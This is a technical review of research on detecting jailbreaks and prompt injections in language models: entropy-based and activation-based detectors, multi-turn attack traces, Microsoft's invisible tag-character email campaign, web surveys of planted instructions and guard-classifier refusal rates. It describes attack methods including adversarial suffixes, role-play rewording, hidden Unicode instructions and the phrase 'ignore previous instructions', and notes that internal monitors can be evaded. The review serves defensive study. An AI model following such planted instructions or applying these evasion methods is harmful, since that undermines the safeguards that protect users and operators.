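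The alarm comes at the ninth token, although no single score is above 2. The sum was last zero at the fourth token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the fifth, which is correct. A single score of 4 in a harmless message would not trigger an alarm, and lower scores afterwards would bring the sum back down. A larger k prevents some false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive. With k set to 0.5, for instance, the sum in the example would peak at 3 and the detector would miss the suffix.

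The target model already calculates the probabilities that the detector needs, so detection adds very little computation. Only someone with access to those probabilities can use the method, which rules out many companies that rent a model.

### How well the running sum works

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 suffix attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. The attacks came from five families, most of which aim for readable text. The researchers chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of three families of fluent attacks, taking half from a collection of questions in many languages and half from a collection of instructions. They repeated the test with six open models and compared the detector with windowed perplexity, using the best of five window lengths for each model.

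| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Running sum, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Running sum, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46 on Llama 2 7B and between 0.49 and 0.51 on the other models. The researchers had selected the harmless prompts to make it fail, so this result is not a discovery about perplexity. The informative comparison is with windowed perplexity. The running sum clearly outperforms it on three models, but its advantage on the other three is small or doubtful.

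These scores are still far from what an operator would need to block prompts. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the alarms came from attacks. Together with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. In a separate test with 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, it caught 84% and flagged 29%. To see where in a message the alarms occurred, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the threshold to flag 10% of harmless prompts, but they don't report what share of attacks the detector caught at that setting.

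Alshaalan and Rodrigues conclude that their method's gain comes mainly from accumulating evidence across tokens, so entropy may not be the important part. On Llama 2 7B, replacing entropy with surprise in the running sum raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.87 and AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92. Scoring single tokens gave an F1 of only 0.70 with entropy and 0.73 with surprise. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. Perplexity is the average of the same surprise values, so these results suggest that those values still contain much of the trace of a fluent suffix and that averaging hides it.

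Length may explain some of the advantage. The researchers matched the two groups on perplexity but don't describe matching them on length, and a running sum has more chances to reach a threshold in a longer message. Each attack consists of a request and a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts were single questions. Testing harmless prompts as long as the attacks would show how much this matters.

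The detector located suffixes well. On Llama 2 7B, it never raised an alarm before the suffix began, whereas windowed perplexity often flagged a stretch that was partly ordinary text. This result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the detector's running sum takes time to build up and all the suffixes came at the end of the message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks in other positions, including instructions planted in a web page, to future work.

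The running sum lost its advantage over windowed perplexity on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers left out one attack family at a time, chose the threshold using the others, and tested it on the missing family. Across three versions of this test, the running sum averaged an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are low partly because each test contained all 1,012 harmless prompts but only one family of 100 to 312 attacks. The AUROC of the two methods remained similar. With a more sensitive setting of k, the running sum was slightly ahead.

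The running sum held up better than windowed perplexity when the researchers replaced the harmless prompts with ones whose perplexities were about three times as high and chose new thresholds. The average F1 of windowed perplexity over the six models fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while that of the running sum stayed at about 0.82. A service that receives technical documents or many languages might therefore benefit more from the running sum, if it can adjust the threshold to its own traffic.

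None of the attacks was designed to evade the running sum, although some were designed to evade Llama Guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that attackers may try to keep the shift in entropy small. The results of Boreiko and colleagues suggest that doing so would make their attacks succeed less often, but nobody has measured by how much. The models are also old (Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, Qwen2.5 from 2024), and the largest has 14 billion parameters. The size of the entropy shift in a current model is unknown.

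The detector is more promising as a first stage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, to send to the first version of Llama Guard, a guard model that took about half a second per prompt. At one threshold, the detector reduced the number of prompts sent to Llama Guard by 42%. Recall fell from 85% to 82%, and precision rose from 77% to 81%. Windowed perplexity reduced the number by 18% at a similar F1.

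A saving of 42% is useful but modest, because 58% of the traffic still goes to the guard. The first stage of the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe passed on only about a tenth of its traffic. An operator should also expect to save somewhat less than 42%, because the threshold was chosen after seeing the results on the same prompts.

*TERM* (2026) uses accumulated evidence to adjust a model's internal activity during a response. It tracks attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In plots of individual prompts, this measure also fluctuates on harmless requests, and *TERM* cautions against labeling a prompt harmful just because there is some evidence of a deviation.

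### Entropy in the middle layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a detector can measure entropy at layers before the last one. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) did this with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. They then measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall over the course of a prompt.

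The most successful measure on two of the three models was the share of steps at which entropy moved in a particular direction, down for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and up for Gemma. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, this measure separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Average entropy was much less consistent across models.

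These results look better than those for the running sum, but they measure something different. Nikolenko and colleagues call the harmful prompts jailbreaks, though the three collections they used consist mostly of harmful requests in plain language, so a detector that recognises them isn't necessarily detecting a disguise.

It may not be detecting harm either. The average AUROC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma when the harmless prompts came from a collection designed to resemble harmful requests. One of these prompts asked how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than harmful ones.

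Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to similar structure and wording. Their measurement at the first layer of Llama supports this. The model has done very little processing at that point, yet the highest entropy in the prompt already gave an AUROC of 0.93 on the original collections. Differences in vocabulary or length could produce that result without any sign of intent. The researchers present their work as an analysis rather than a finished detector, and list comparisons with prompt length, perplexity and adaptive attacks as future work.

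### Entropy in the first words of the reply

A jailbreak may also leave a trace in the model's answer. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, reasoned that a safety-trained model is confident both when it answers a harmless question and when it refuses a plainly harmful one. It should be less confident when a jailbreak succeeds, because it is then producing text that its training made unlikely.

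Their detector, SENTRY, lets the model write ten tokens and measures how surprising each was to the model that wrote it. It gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. The score is the weighted average:

score = Σ w × (−ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave a token, w is the token's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Their negative logarithms are about 0.11 and 1.20, so the score is about 0.93. With equal weights it would be about 0.65.

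In the main test, each model received 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for jailbreaks. SENTRY caught all the successful jailbreaks on that model, with a precision of 72%. On Vicuna, a model with little safety training, jailbreaks scored no higher than other prompts, and SENTRY caught only 33%. This fits the explanation, since a model that hardly ever refuses should show little uncertainty when it complies.

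SENTRY also had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 on most models, but the test setup favoured SENTRY. Llama Guard classifies the content of an answer, and it received only the first ten tokens, which may not yet contain anything harmful.

The jailbreaks were fixed templates, not suffixes found by search. In the main test, all 50 jailbreaks for a model used the same template with different requests, so they amount to one attack per model. The template also set the style of the reply, which could make the first words surprising even for a harmless request. Putting harmless requests in the templates would have tested this.

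The threshold is a bigger problem. Rubenbauer and colleagues set it at the score that three-quarters of harmless prompts stay below, so the detector flags the other quarter. For Llama 3 8B, they used the 50 harmless prompts to set the threshold at 0.21. They later scored 2,000 more prompts that the model had not refused. The typical score was 0.24, so the original threshold would probably have flagged more than half of them. A threshold of 0.34 would have flagged a quarter of the larger set, but it would have missed slightly more than a quarter of the jailbreaks.

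Rubenbauer and colleagues recommend SENTRY only as an additional safeguard. They assume that attackers will not design prompts to keep the model's uncertainty low, and suggest combining the score with other signs in case attackers do.

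## Experiments on requests reworded in ordinary language

A story in which a master baker gives the bread recipe consists of ordinary letters, words and sentences, so detectors that measure spelling, token counts, perplexity or entropy find little that is unusual. An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, none of which looks suspicious alone.

To give a useful answer, the target model still has to work out what the user wants, so a trace may remain in its internal activity. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists.

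### Separating the goal from the framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into a goal, what the user wants, and a framing, how the user presents it. The paper's detector, FrameShield, looks for unusual framings.

To create the training data, GPT-4.1 rewrote published jailbreaks and harmless prompts in two ways. Some rewrites kept the framing and changed the goal. For example, a prompt in which a master baker explains how to make bread might have him explain how to make cheese instead. Other rewrites kept the goal and changed the framing, so that a grandmother might give the bread recipe in a letter. Including the goals without any framing, the dataset had 6,269 prompts, which formed about 176,000 pairs that shared either a goal or a framing.

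A small network called ReDAct then converts the target's internal activity into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training leaves the target model unchanged. It makes the goal lists similar for prompts with the same goal and different for other prompts, and does the same for framing. It also discourages overlap between the two lists and requires the two together to contain enough information to reconstruct the original activity.

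FrameShield calculates its anomaly score from the framing list:

1. It collects the framing lists of about 1,200 harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they vary most.
2. It sets aside the main directions, which account for 80% of the variation. These capture the ways in which harmless framings commonly differ.
3. In each remaining direction, it measures how far a new prompt lies from the harmless average, in standard deviations. It squares these distances and adds them up.

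In symbols,

score = Σ z²

where z is the distance in one of the remaining directions. With three such directions, a prompt one standard deviation away in each scores 3, and a prompt that is 2, 2 and 3 away scores 17. If the distances follow independent bell curves, 95% of harmless prompts score below about 7.8. FrameShield uses a threshold of this kind, so it would flag the second prompt.

### FrameShield's results on harmless stories

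Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses the target model's internal activity. They tested one version of FrameShield on the model's last layer and another on the layer that best separated 125 harmless prompts from 125 harmful ones.

The published results for FrameShield include accuracy and F1 scores but no false positive rates. If all eight target models received the same test prompts, these scores are consistent with each other only if about half of the prompts were harmful. Under that assumption, the share of harmless prompts that FrameShield flagged can be estimated to within about six percentage points.

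| Target model | JBShield, accuracy | Last layer, accuracy | Last layer, harmless flagged (estimate) | Chosen layer, accuracy | Chosen layer, harmless flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 4% | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 82% | 80% | 15% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 65% | 81% | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 38% | 81% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 2% | 76% | 1% |
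| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 65% | 74% | under 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 9% | 94% | under 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 20% | 89% | under 4% |

The chosen-layer version was more accurate than JBShield on every model, but it often missed many attacks. It caught only about half of the harmful prompts on Llama 3 and Mistral, while flagging about 1% of the harmless ones. The last-layer version would be unusable on several models because it flagged too many harmless prompts, although its threshold was meant to flag only about 5% of them.

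Many of the harmless prompts are fiction or role-play, such as a request for a scene in a novel where colleagues plan a safe way home from a bar. The estimates therefore roughly indicate how often FrameShield would flag real writers. They are only rough because GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, and some contain assurances such as "purely for fictional purposes" that few novelists would add. The labels are also debatable. One prompt whose goal is labeled harmless asks for a chapter with step-by-step techniques for recruiting people into a cult.

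Honest and dishonest users can choose the same framing. If ReDAct separated goal and framing perfectly, a harmless request and a harmful one set in the same film scene would get the same score, and FrameShield would have to flag both or neither. Farzam and colleagues don't aim for perfect separation, and argue that some overlap helps detection. In Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal explained 18%. FrameShield may therefore detect harmful goals almost as much as unusual framings.

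Its results on unfamiliar goals support this suspicion. A detector that measured only framing should work equally well for every goal. When the researchers tested the chosen-layer version on categories of goal that its reference prompts did not include, accuracy fell on five of the eight models, by as much as 29 percentage points on Qwen2.5 7B, and rose on the other three.

It may make more sense to remove the framing and examine the goal. *InDe-LLM* (2026) describes such a defence. A harmless-looking context makes the model's internal activity on a harmful prompt more like its activity on ordinary prompts, so the defence tries to isolate the part that reflects harmful intention. This would detect harm rather than the disguise.

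### Following a prompt through the layers

A prompt's representation changes from layer to layer, and many detectors examine only one layer or a few. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* presents a detector, MTK, that follows the prompt through all of them. It requires no examples of jailbreaks, only a reference collection of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones. It works as follows:

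1. At each layer, MTK sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten closest harmless ones and averages their positions in this order. If the ten nearest neighbours are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are all harmful, it is at least 25.5.
3. The averages from all layers form a sequence, with 32 numbers for Llama 2 7B.
4. An isolation forest, trained only on harmless prompts, scores how unusual the sequence is. This method splits the data at random points again and again, and an unusual sequence tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

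Harmless prompts usually stay close to other harmless prompts. In plots for one attack, jailbreaks moved towards harmful prompts in the middle layers and back towards harmless ones in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the harmful request and the text around it compete as the model processes the prompt.

In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, MTK detected three attacks that use a language model to reword the request, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.98. The harmless prompts included both ordinary chat messages and questions with alarming words. This is fairly strong evidence that fluent rewording leaves a measurable trace inside these models. But MTK measures closeness to harmful prompts, so the trace probably comes at least partly from the harmful request rather than the disguise.

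About a third of the harmful reference prompts came from the same collection as the requests behind the attacks, which could have made the test too easy. But in a smaller experiment, harmful references from another collection worked about as well.

### Alarming words and attacks aimed at the detector

The researchers tested MTK under two conditions that earlier detectors had handled poorly. One was harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. With a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, MTK caught 95% of attacks and flagged 2% of these harmless prompts with alarming words.

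SelfDefend, which gets a verdict from a second language model, caught 99% of the same attacks but flagged 55% of the alarming prompts. SmoothLLM, which makes small changes to the prompt and compares the answers, came close to MTK, catching 95% of attacks and flagging 4% of the alarming prompts.

MTK had an advantage because 200 of its 800 harmless reference prompts came from the benchmark that supplied the alarming test prompts. That probably explains why it flagged alarming prompts less often than ordinary ones. When the researchers gave the other detectors similar examples, SelfDefend still flagged 26% of the alarming prompts, and SmoothLLM flagged 2% but caught only 81% of attacks. So the examples alone don't explain MTK's result, but a test with alarming prompts from another source would be more convincing.

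The other condition was an adaptive attack by someone with full access to the target model and the detector. MTK caught 76% of these attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four earlier detectors caught between 0% and 28%. The researchers also estimated how often an attack would both succeed and escape detection:

success and escape = success rate × (1 − detection rate)

On Llama 2, this gives 0.72 × 0.24, or about 17%. The figure for Vicuna is 13%, and those for the earlier detectors range from 48% to 92%. The formula holds only if a detector catches successful and unsuccessful attempts equally often, which may not be true.

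MTK's result is encouraging, but a better attack may exist. The order of a prompt's neighbours changes in jumps, so an automated search can't improve a prompt gradually, and the researchers' search had to use approximations instead. Across 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate varied from 29% to 100%, although no version had more than a 19% chance of both succeeding and escaping detection.

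Both tests used adversarial suffixes rather than reworded requests, so it is unknown how well MTK would detect rewording designed to evade it. Its 5% false positive rate is also too high for blocking prompts, since MTK would wrongly flag about 50,000 of every million harmless prompts.

### Requests spread over a conversation

An attacker who spreads a request over a conversation may start with general background and ask for slightly more each time. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, looked for traces of such attacks in how the conversations progress. They converted each message into a list of numbers, using either weighted word counts or a language model separate from the one under attack. They treated each list as a point and the conversation as a path through the points, then measured features such as the path's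 length, its speed and how often it turned back.

A language model attacked four models, including itself, in 7,525 conversations. Each conversation lasted at most eight turns, where a turn is one message and one reply. About 70% of the attacks succeeded. A classifier used the shape of the path to predict whether an attack had succeeded, and its AUROC was 0.991.

The number of turns explains nearly all of this result. A successful attack ended as soon as a judge model classified it as successful, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed attack always continued to the eighth turn. A program could therefore identify most successes by checking only whether the conversation had ended early.

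Removing the number of turns from the classifier's input made no difference, because other features, such as path length, still revealed it. For example, if every step between messages has a length of 1, a three-turn conversation has six messages and a path length of 5, while an eight-turn conversation has 16 messages and a path length of 15. A monitor can't use this difference during a live conversation, because the conversation's final length isn't available yet.

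Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To express how much of the original signal was left, they used a formula that assumes bell-shaped scores:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between successful and failed attacks in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of about 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.70 to a d of about 0.74. Their squares are about 11.2 and 0.55, so about 5% of the signal remained, as measured by d².

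The features that remained included the timing of sudden shifts and long stretches in which some part of the path moved steadily in one direction. None was important in all four combinations of classifier and message representation. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest that steady movement may reflect the target model gradually becoming more compliant.

The early turns gave some signal, with an AUROC of 0.65 from the first four turns and 0.61 from the first two. Llama Guard 4 reached 0.57 on six turns and did no better than guessing on four. But this comparison included all the failed attacks and only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful ones, because the rest had succeeded before the sixth turn. The early signal therefore comes from unusually slow attacks and may not hold for faster ones, which are the most important to catch.

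The study also included no harmless conversations, so the classifier's false positive rate on them is unknown. The study tested whether the classifier can tell successful attacks from failed ones, but an operator needs to tell attacks from ordinary chats. A student who asks increasingly detailed questions about chemistry might follow a path similar to an attacker's. All the attacks used one strategy, so the classifier's performance on other strategies is also unknown.

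### Evading and improving internal monitors

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also evade monitors that read a model's internal activity. Some designs are harder to evade than others.

Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is becoming more urgent. Lindsey's main concern there is misbehaviour by the model itself, so the assessment applies only indirectly to reworded prompts.

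As models grow more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more of what a model does.

### What rewording costs the attacker

A disguise that passes every detector is still of limited use if it makes the answer worse. Checking the quality of a harmful answer takes expertise, so *The Jailbreak Tax* used harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. One version reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused these 93% of the time. The experiment kept only problems that the model could solve when they were about something harmless, such as unicorns. This made it less likely that the rewording itself caused the errors.

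They defined the loss as

loss = (A − J) / A

where A is the model's normal accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 60% right after a jailbreak, it has lost a third of its accuracy. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the measure separates the quality of the answers from the success rate of the attack.

The loss was very large for some methods in which a language model rewrote the request, but minimal for one that left the question unchanged and put examples of compliance before it. A rewrite may drop or change a detail that the answer depends on. The researchers tried to prevent this in some versions by telling the rewriting model to change only the context.

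*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how much accuracy newer models lose under jailbreaks, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. For role-play and other disguises without a cipher, the loss was generally below 10% on every model more capable than Haiku 4.5. Ciphers caused larger losses, largely because weaker models failed to decode them.

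The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to cause larger losses, so long, elaborate disguises may be easier to notice and less useful to an attacker.

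The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. The later one tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a persistent attacker could get, but it makes the measured loss of accuracy smaller. Its jailbreaks were also fixed templates that left the question intact or encoded it by a rule. None used a language model to rewrite the request, the method that caused some of the largest losses in the earlier study. The later results are good evidence that a fictional setting reduces a strong model's accuracy only a little, but they don't show how much accuracy such a model loses when the question itself is reworded.

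## Records from deployed systems

In most experiments on prompts, researchers make or collect the attacks and choose the harmless text to compare them with. Companies that run email services and chatbots receive the real mixture of attacks and harmless text, and a few have published counts. The most detailed account of a disguise's trace in real traffic comes from email, where Microsoft described a large phishing campaign in September 2026.

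### Invisible characters in email

The campaign used tag characters, a range of Unicode that mirrors the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Most programs don't display them. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text, a use that is now largely obsolete. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a blog post from October 2024, links to a file with the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets. Some browsers show only the brackets, though several readers saw a row of garbled symbols. Language models can read the hidden letters, apparently because their training text contained such characters. By January 2024, security researchers had used tag characters to give ChatGPT instructions that a person couldn't see.

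Microsoft wrote a signature to find prompt injections of this kind in email. The first version flagged any message that contained a tag character, so it kept flagging harmless messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Each of these emoji consists of a plain flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for the country, such as "gbwls" for Wales. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless. They came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding such messages.

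On 8 February 2026, the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on 26 February, the busiest day, 2.37 million. (8 February was a Sunday, when companies send less email, but matches had been low all the previous week too.)

Microsoft checked a sample of the messages and found phishing emails offering business loans and credit lines, with no hidden instructions. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would miss it and a classifier's tokenizer might split it into unfamiliar pieces. The signature had correctly detected the disguise, but the senders were using it for a different purpose. Because Microsoft checked only a sample, the millions of matches could still include a few real prompt injections.

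Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) had already described phishing emails that split keywords with invisible characters. The new campaign also split keywords, using characters that had become well known through AI security research.

### A strong signal that was rarely needed

Microsoft calls tag characters a high-confidence signal because ordinary mail rarely contains them. But on 8 February, any given message that matched the signature was probably harmless, while over the whole campaign about 96% of matches came from its finance-themed senders. The difference arose because attacks had become far more common, while the signature stayed the same.

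The signal also added little to Microsoft's other defences. Sender and link reputation checks, authentication checks, spam and phishing classifiers, and other layers that did not depend on the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the messages. Microsoft can also take a picture of a message and read the visible text from it, which makes invisible characters irrelevant.

The senders disguised the text of their messages but not how they sent them. About 98.5% of the messages had the same pattern in the technical sender address, and about 92% came from a single block of network addresses. Legitimate newsletters also come from that block, because it belongs to ActiveCampaign, a marketing platform that the senders were abusing. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation produces the same result with or without the invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious.

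A layer that catches the last 1% can still be worthwhile, since 1% of the matches on the busiest day would have been about 23,700 messages. Microsoft does not report how many messages the tag characters alone revealed.

The disguise was also temporary. According to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, the security company Fortra had documented the wider campaign in September 2025, before the senders used tag characters. Heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May 2026, but the campaign continued. A filter that relied on them would have missed the campaign before February and most of it after May.

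Even at its peak, on 26 February, this disguise appeared in a small share of all phishing. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first three months of 2026, or about 92 million a day. The 2.37 million messages that used the disguise on its peak day were less than 3% of that average, if the two counts are comparable.

### Instructions planted in web pages

Web pages are easier for outsiders to study than email because anyone can download an archive of them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in one such archive, Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Two reviewers checked the matches, some of them in groups. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 (43%) were real prompt injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about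 prompt injection.

Google had the same difficulty when it searched Common Crawl for planted instructions, as part of a report published in April 2026. Most matches were harmless, so it had its Gemini model classify them and people review the results. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), another survey of planted instructions, would probably match such a search itself, because it quotes several injections and begins with a notice telling AI agents not to follow them.

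The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million, so nearly all the alarms from a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be false.

Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two search services for internet servers, which brought the total to 15,387. At least 87% of the injections were invisible to people viewing the pages. Just over half were in HTTP headers, which servers send along with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in code comments, or in text that was tiny or the same colour as the background. A filter that reads the raw page can still match such text.

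The way an injection is hidden in a page can also help a model recognise it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML. Errors explain part of this difference, because the HTML was often too long for smaller models and 20.3% of the HTML trials ended in errors. But the rate was also 1.1% when the models received a shorter snapshot of the page's structure, and only 3.5% of those trials ended in errors. An operator who strips the formatting before passing a page to a model may therefore remove a useful trace.

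Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, which suggests that a short list of signatures could catch nearly all of them. But this is partly a result of the search method, which could find only injections that used known phrases. That also makes it unsurprising that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its current task. Khodayari and colleagues considered perplexity and trained classifiers, but judged that they needed too much computation for over a billion pages. Their search would have missed an instruction in Base64, or one whose key words contained look-alike letters, so the survey can't show how common these disguises are. A search for English phrases also can't find encrypted instructions, like those reported in August 2026 to have reached the chatbots Grok and Gemini.

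### How often attackers disguise the text

Unit 42 instead used web pages that its parent company's security products encounter, and sorted the instructions planted in them by method. Social engineering, which includes false claims of authority and role-play, accounted for 85.2%. Another 7.0% imitated the syntax of structured data, and 2.1% repeated the instruction in several languages. Splitting an instruction across parts of a page and garbling its text each accounted for 1.8%. All other methods made up the remaining 2.1%, so altered characters, encodings, splitting and garbling together accounted for at most 5.7%.

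Some attackers use many disguises at once. Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The disguises included invisible characters, look-alike letters and Base64, and the page's author had labelled the methods in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a real ad-review system.

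The share of instructions found to be visible depends heavily on where researchers look and what they count. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of instructions as visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 1.5% of theirs were visible. One reason may be that Khodayari and colleagues included HTTP headers. They also counted every copy of an instruction, and a site can repeat the same one on all its pages. One template appeared on 1,463 pages across only two sites.

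Many of the people who plant instructions aren't trying to attack anyone. About 4,100 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated collection, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Google also found many pranks and attempts to promote a business. It reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no counts.

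The evidence on jailbreaks comes mainly from prompts that people share online. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that the most common type was pretending, such as giving the model a role to play, and that more complex prompts were rarer. Students whom Giarrusso and colleagues asked to attack a model also used role-play more than any other disguise.

Such collections may exaggerate the popularity of role-play. Anyone can reuse a role-play template by inserting a new request. People have less reason to share an encoded request, because each new request has to be encoded separately. Some attackers also keep their prompts private. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreaks typically appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord, and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to post prompts on public platforms, so that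 the prompts would escape detection. Both collections are from 2023, and attackers' habits may have changed since.

A contest can reveal methods that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part. They tried encodings, text in images, role-play and gradual escalation, among other methods. The two main strategies in the most successful reports were rewording questions to look harmless and drawing out very long answers, which scored well because they covered so much.

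This doesn't necessarily mean that attackers prefer rewording to encodings, because the participants faced guard models trained on disguised requests, and encodings may have failed more often.

### Refusals on real traffic

The guards in that contest classify content as harmful or not, using written rules about what is allowed. Sharma and colleagues also trained the guard that checks prompts to block attempts to disguise the exchange by setting up coded communication or making the answer unintelligible without the prompt. Asking for a code could therefore trigger a refusal, even if the guard couldn't detect what the code would conceal.

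The contest version was far too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version with better training and new thresholds wrongly refused about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

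Cunningham and colleagues measured the system's 2026 successor more precisely. They ran it for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it classified real messages but nothing acted on the results. It would have refused 0.05% of them. They also compared four designs, and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

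| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points measured for the original system in 2025. The drop is about 32% from the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues tested themselves, and two of the other designs had even lower refusal rates. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs little extra compute, because its first stage uses internal activity that the target model computes anyway.

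The gain in security is plausible but uncertain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. Even if participants' skill and effort had been the same, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

There is also good reason to expect a guard to detect disguised attacks better if it reads the whole exchange. An attacker may scatter the pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text, which leaves little for a guard to flag in the prompt, but the model has to put the pieces together to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the result often resembled the ciphers their guards had learned to block, so the attack became detectable once the answer began.

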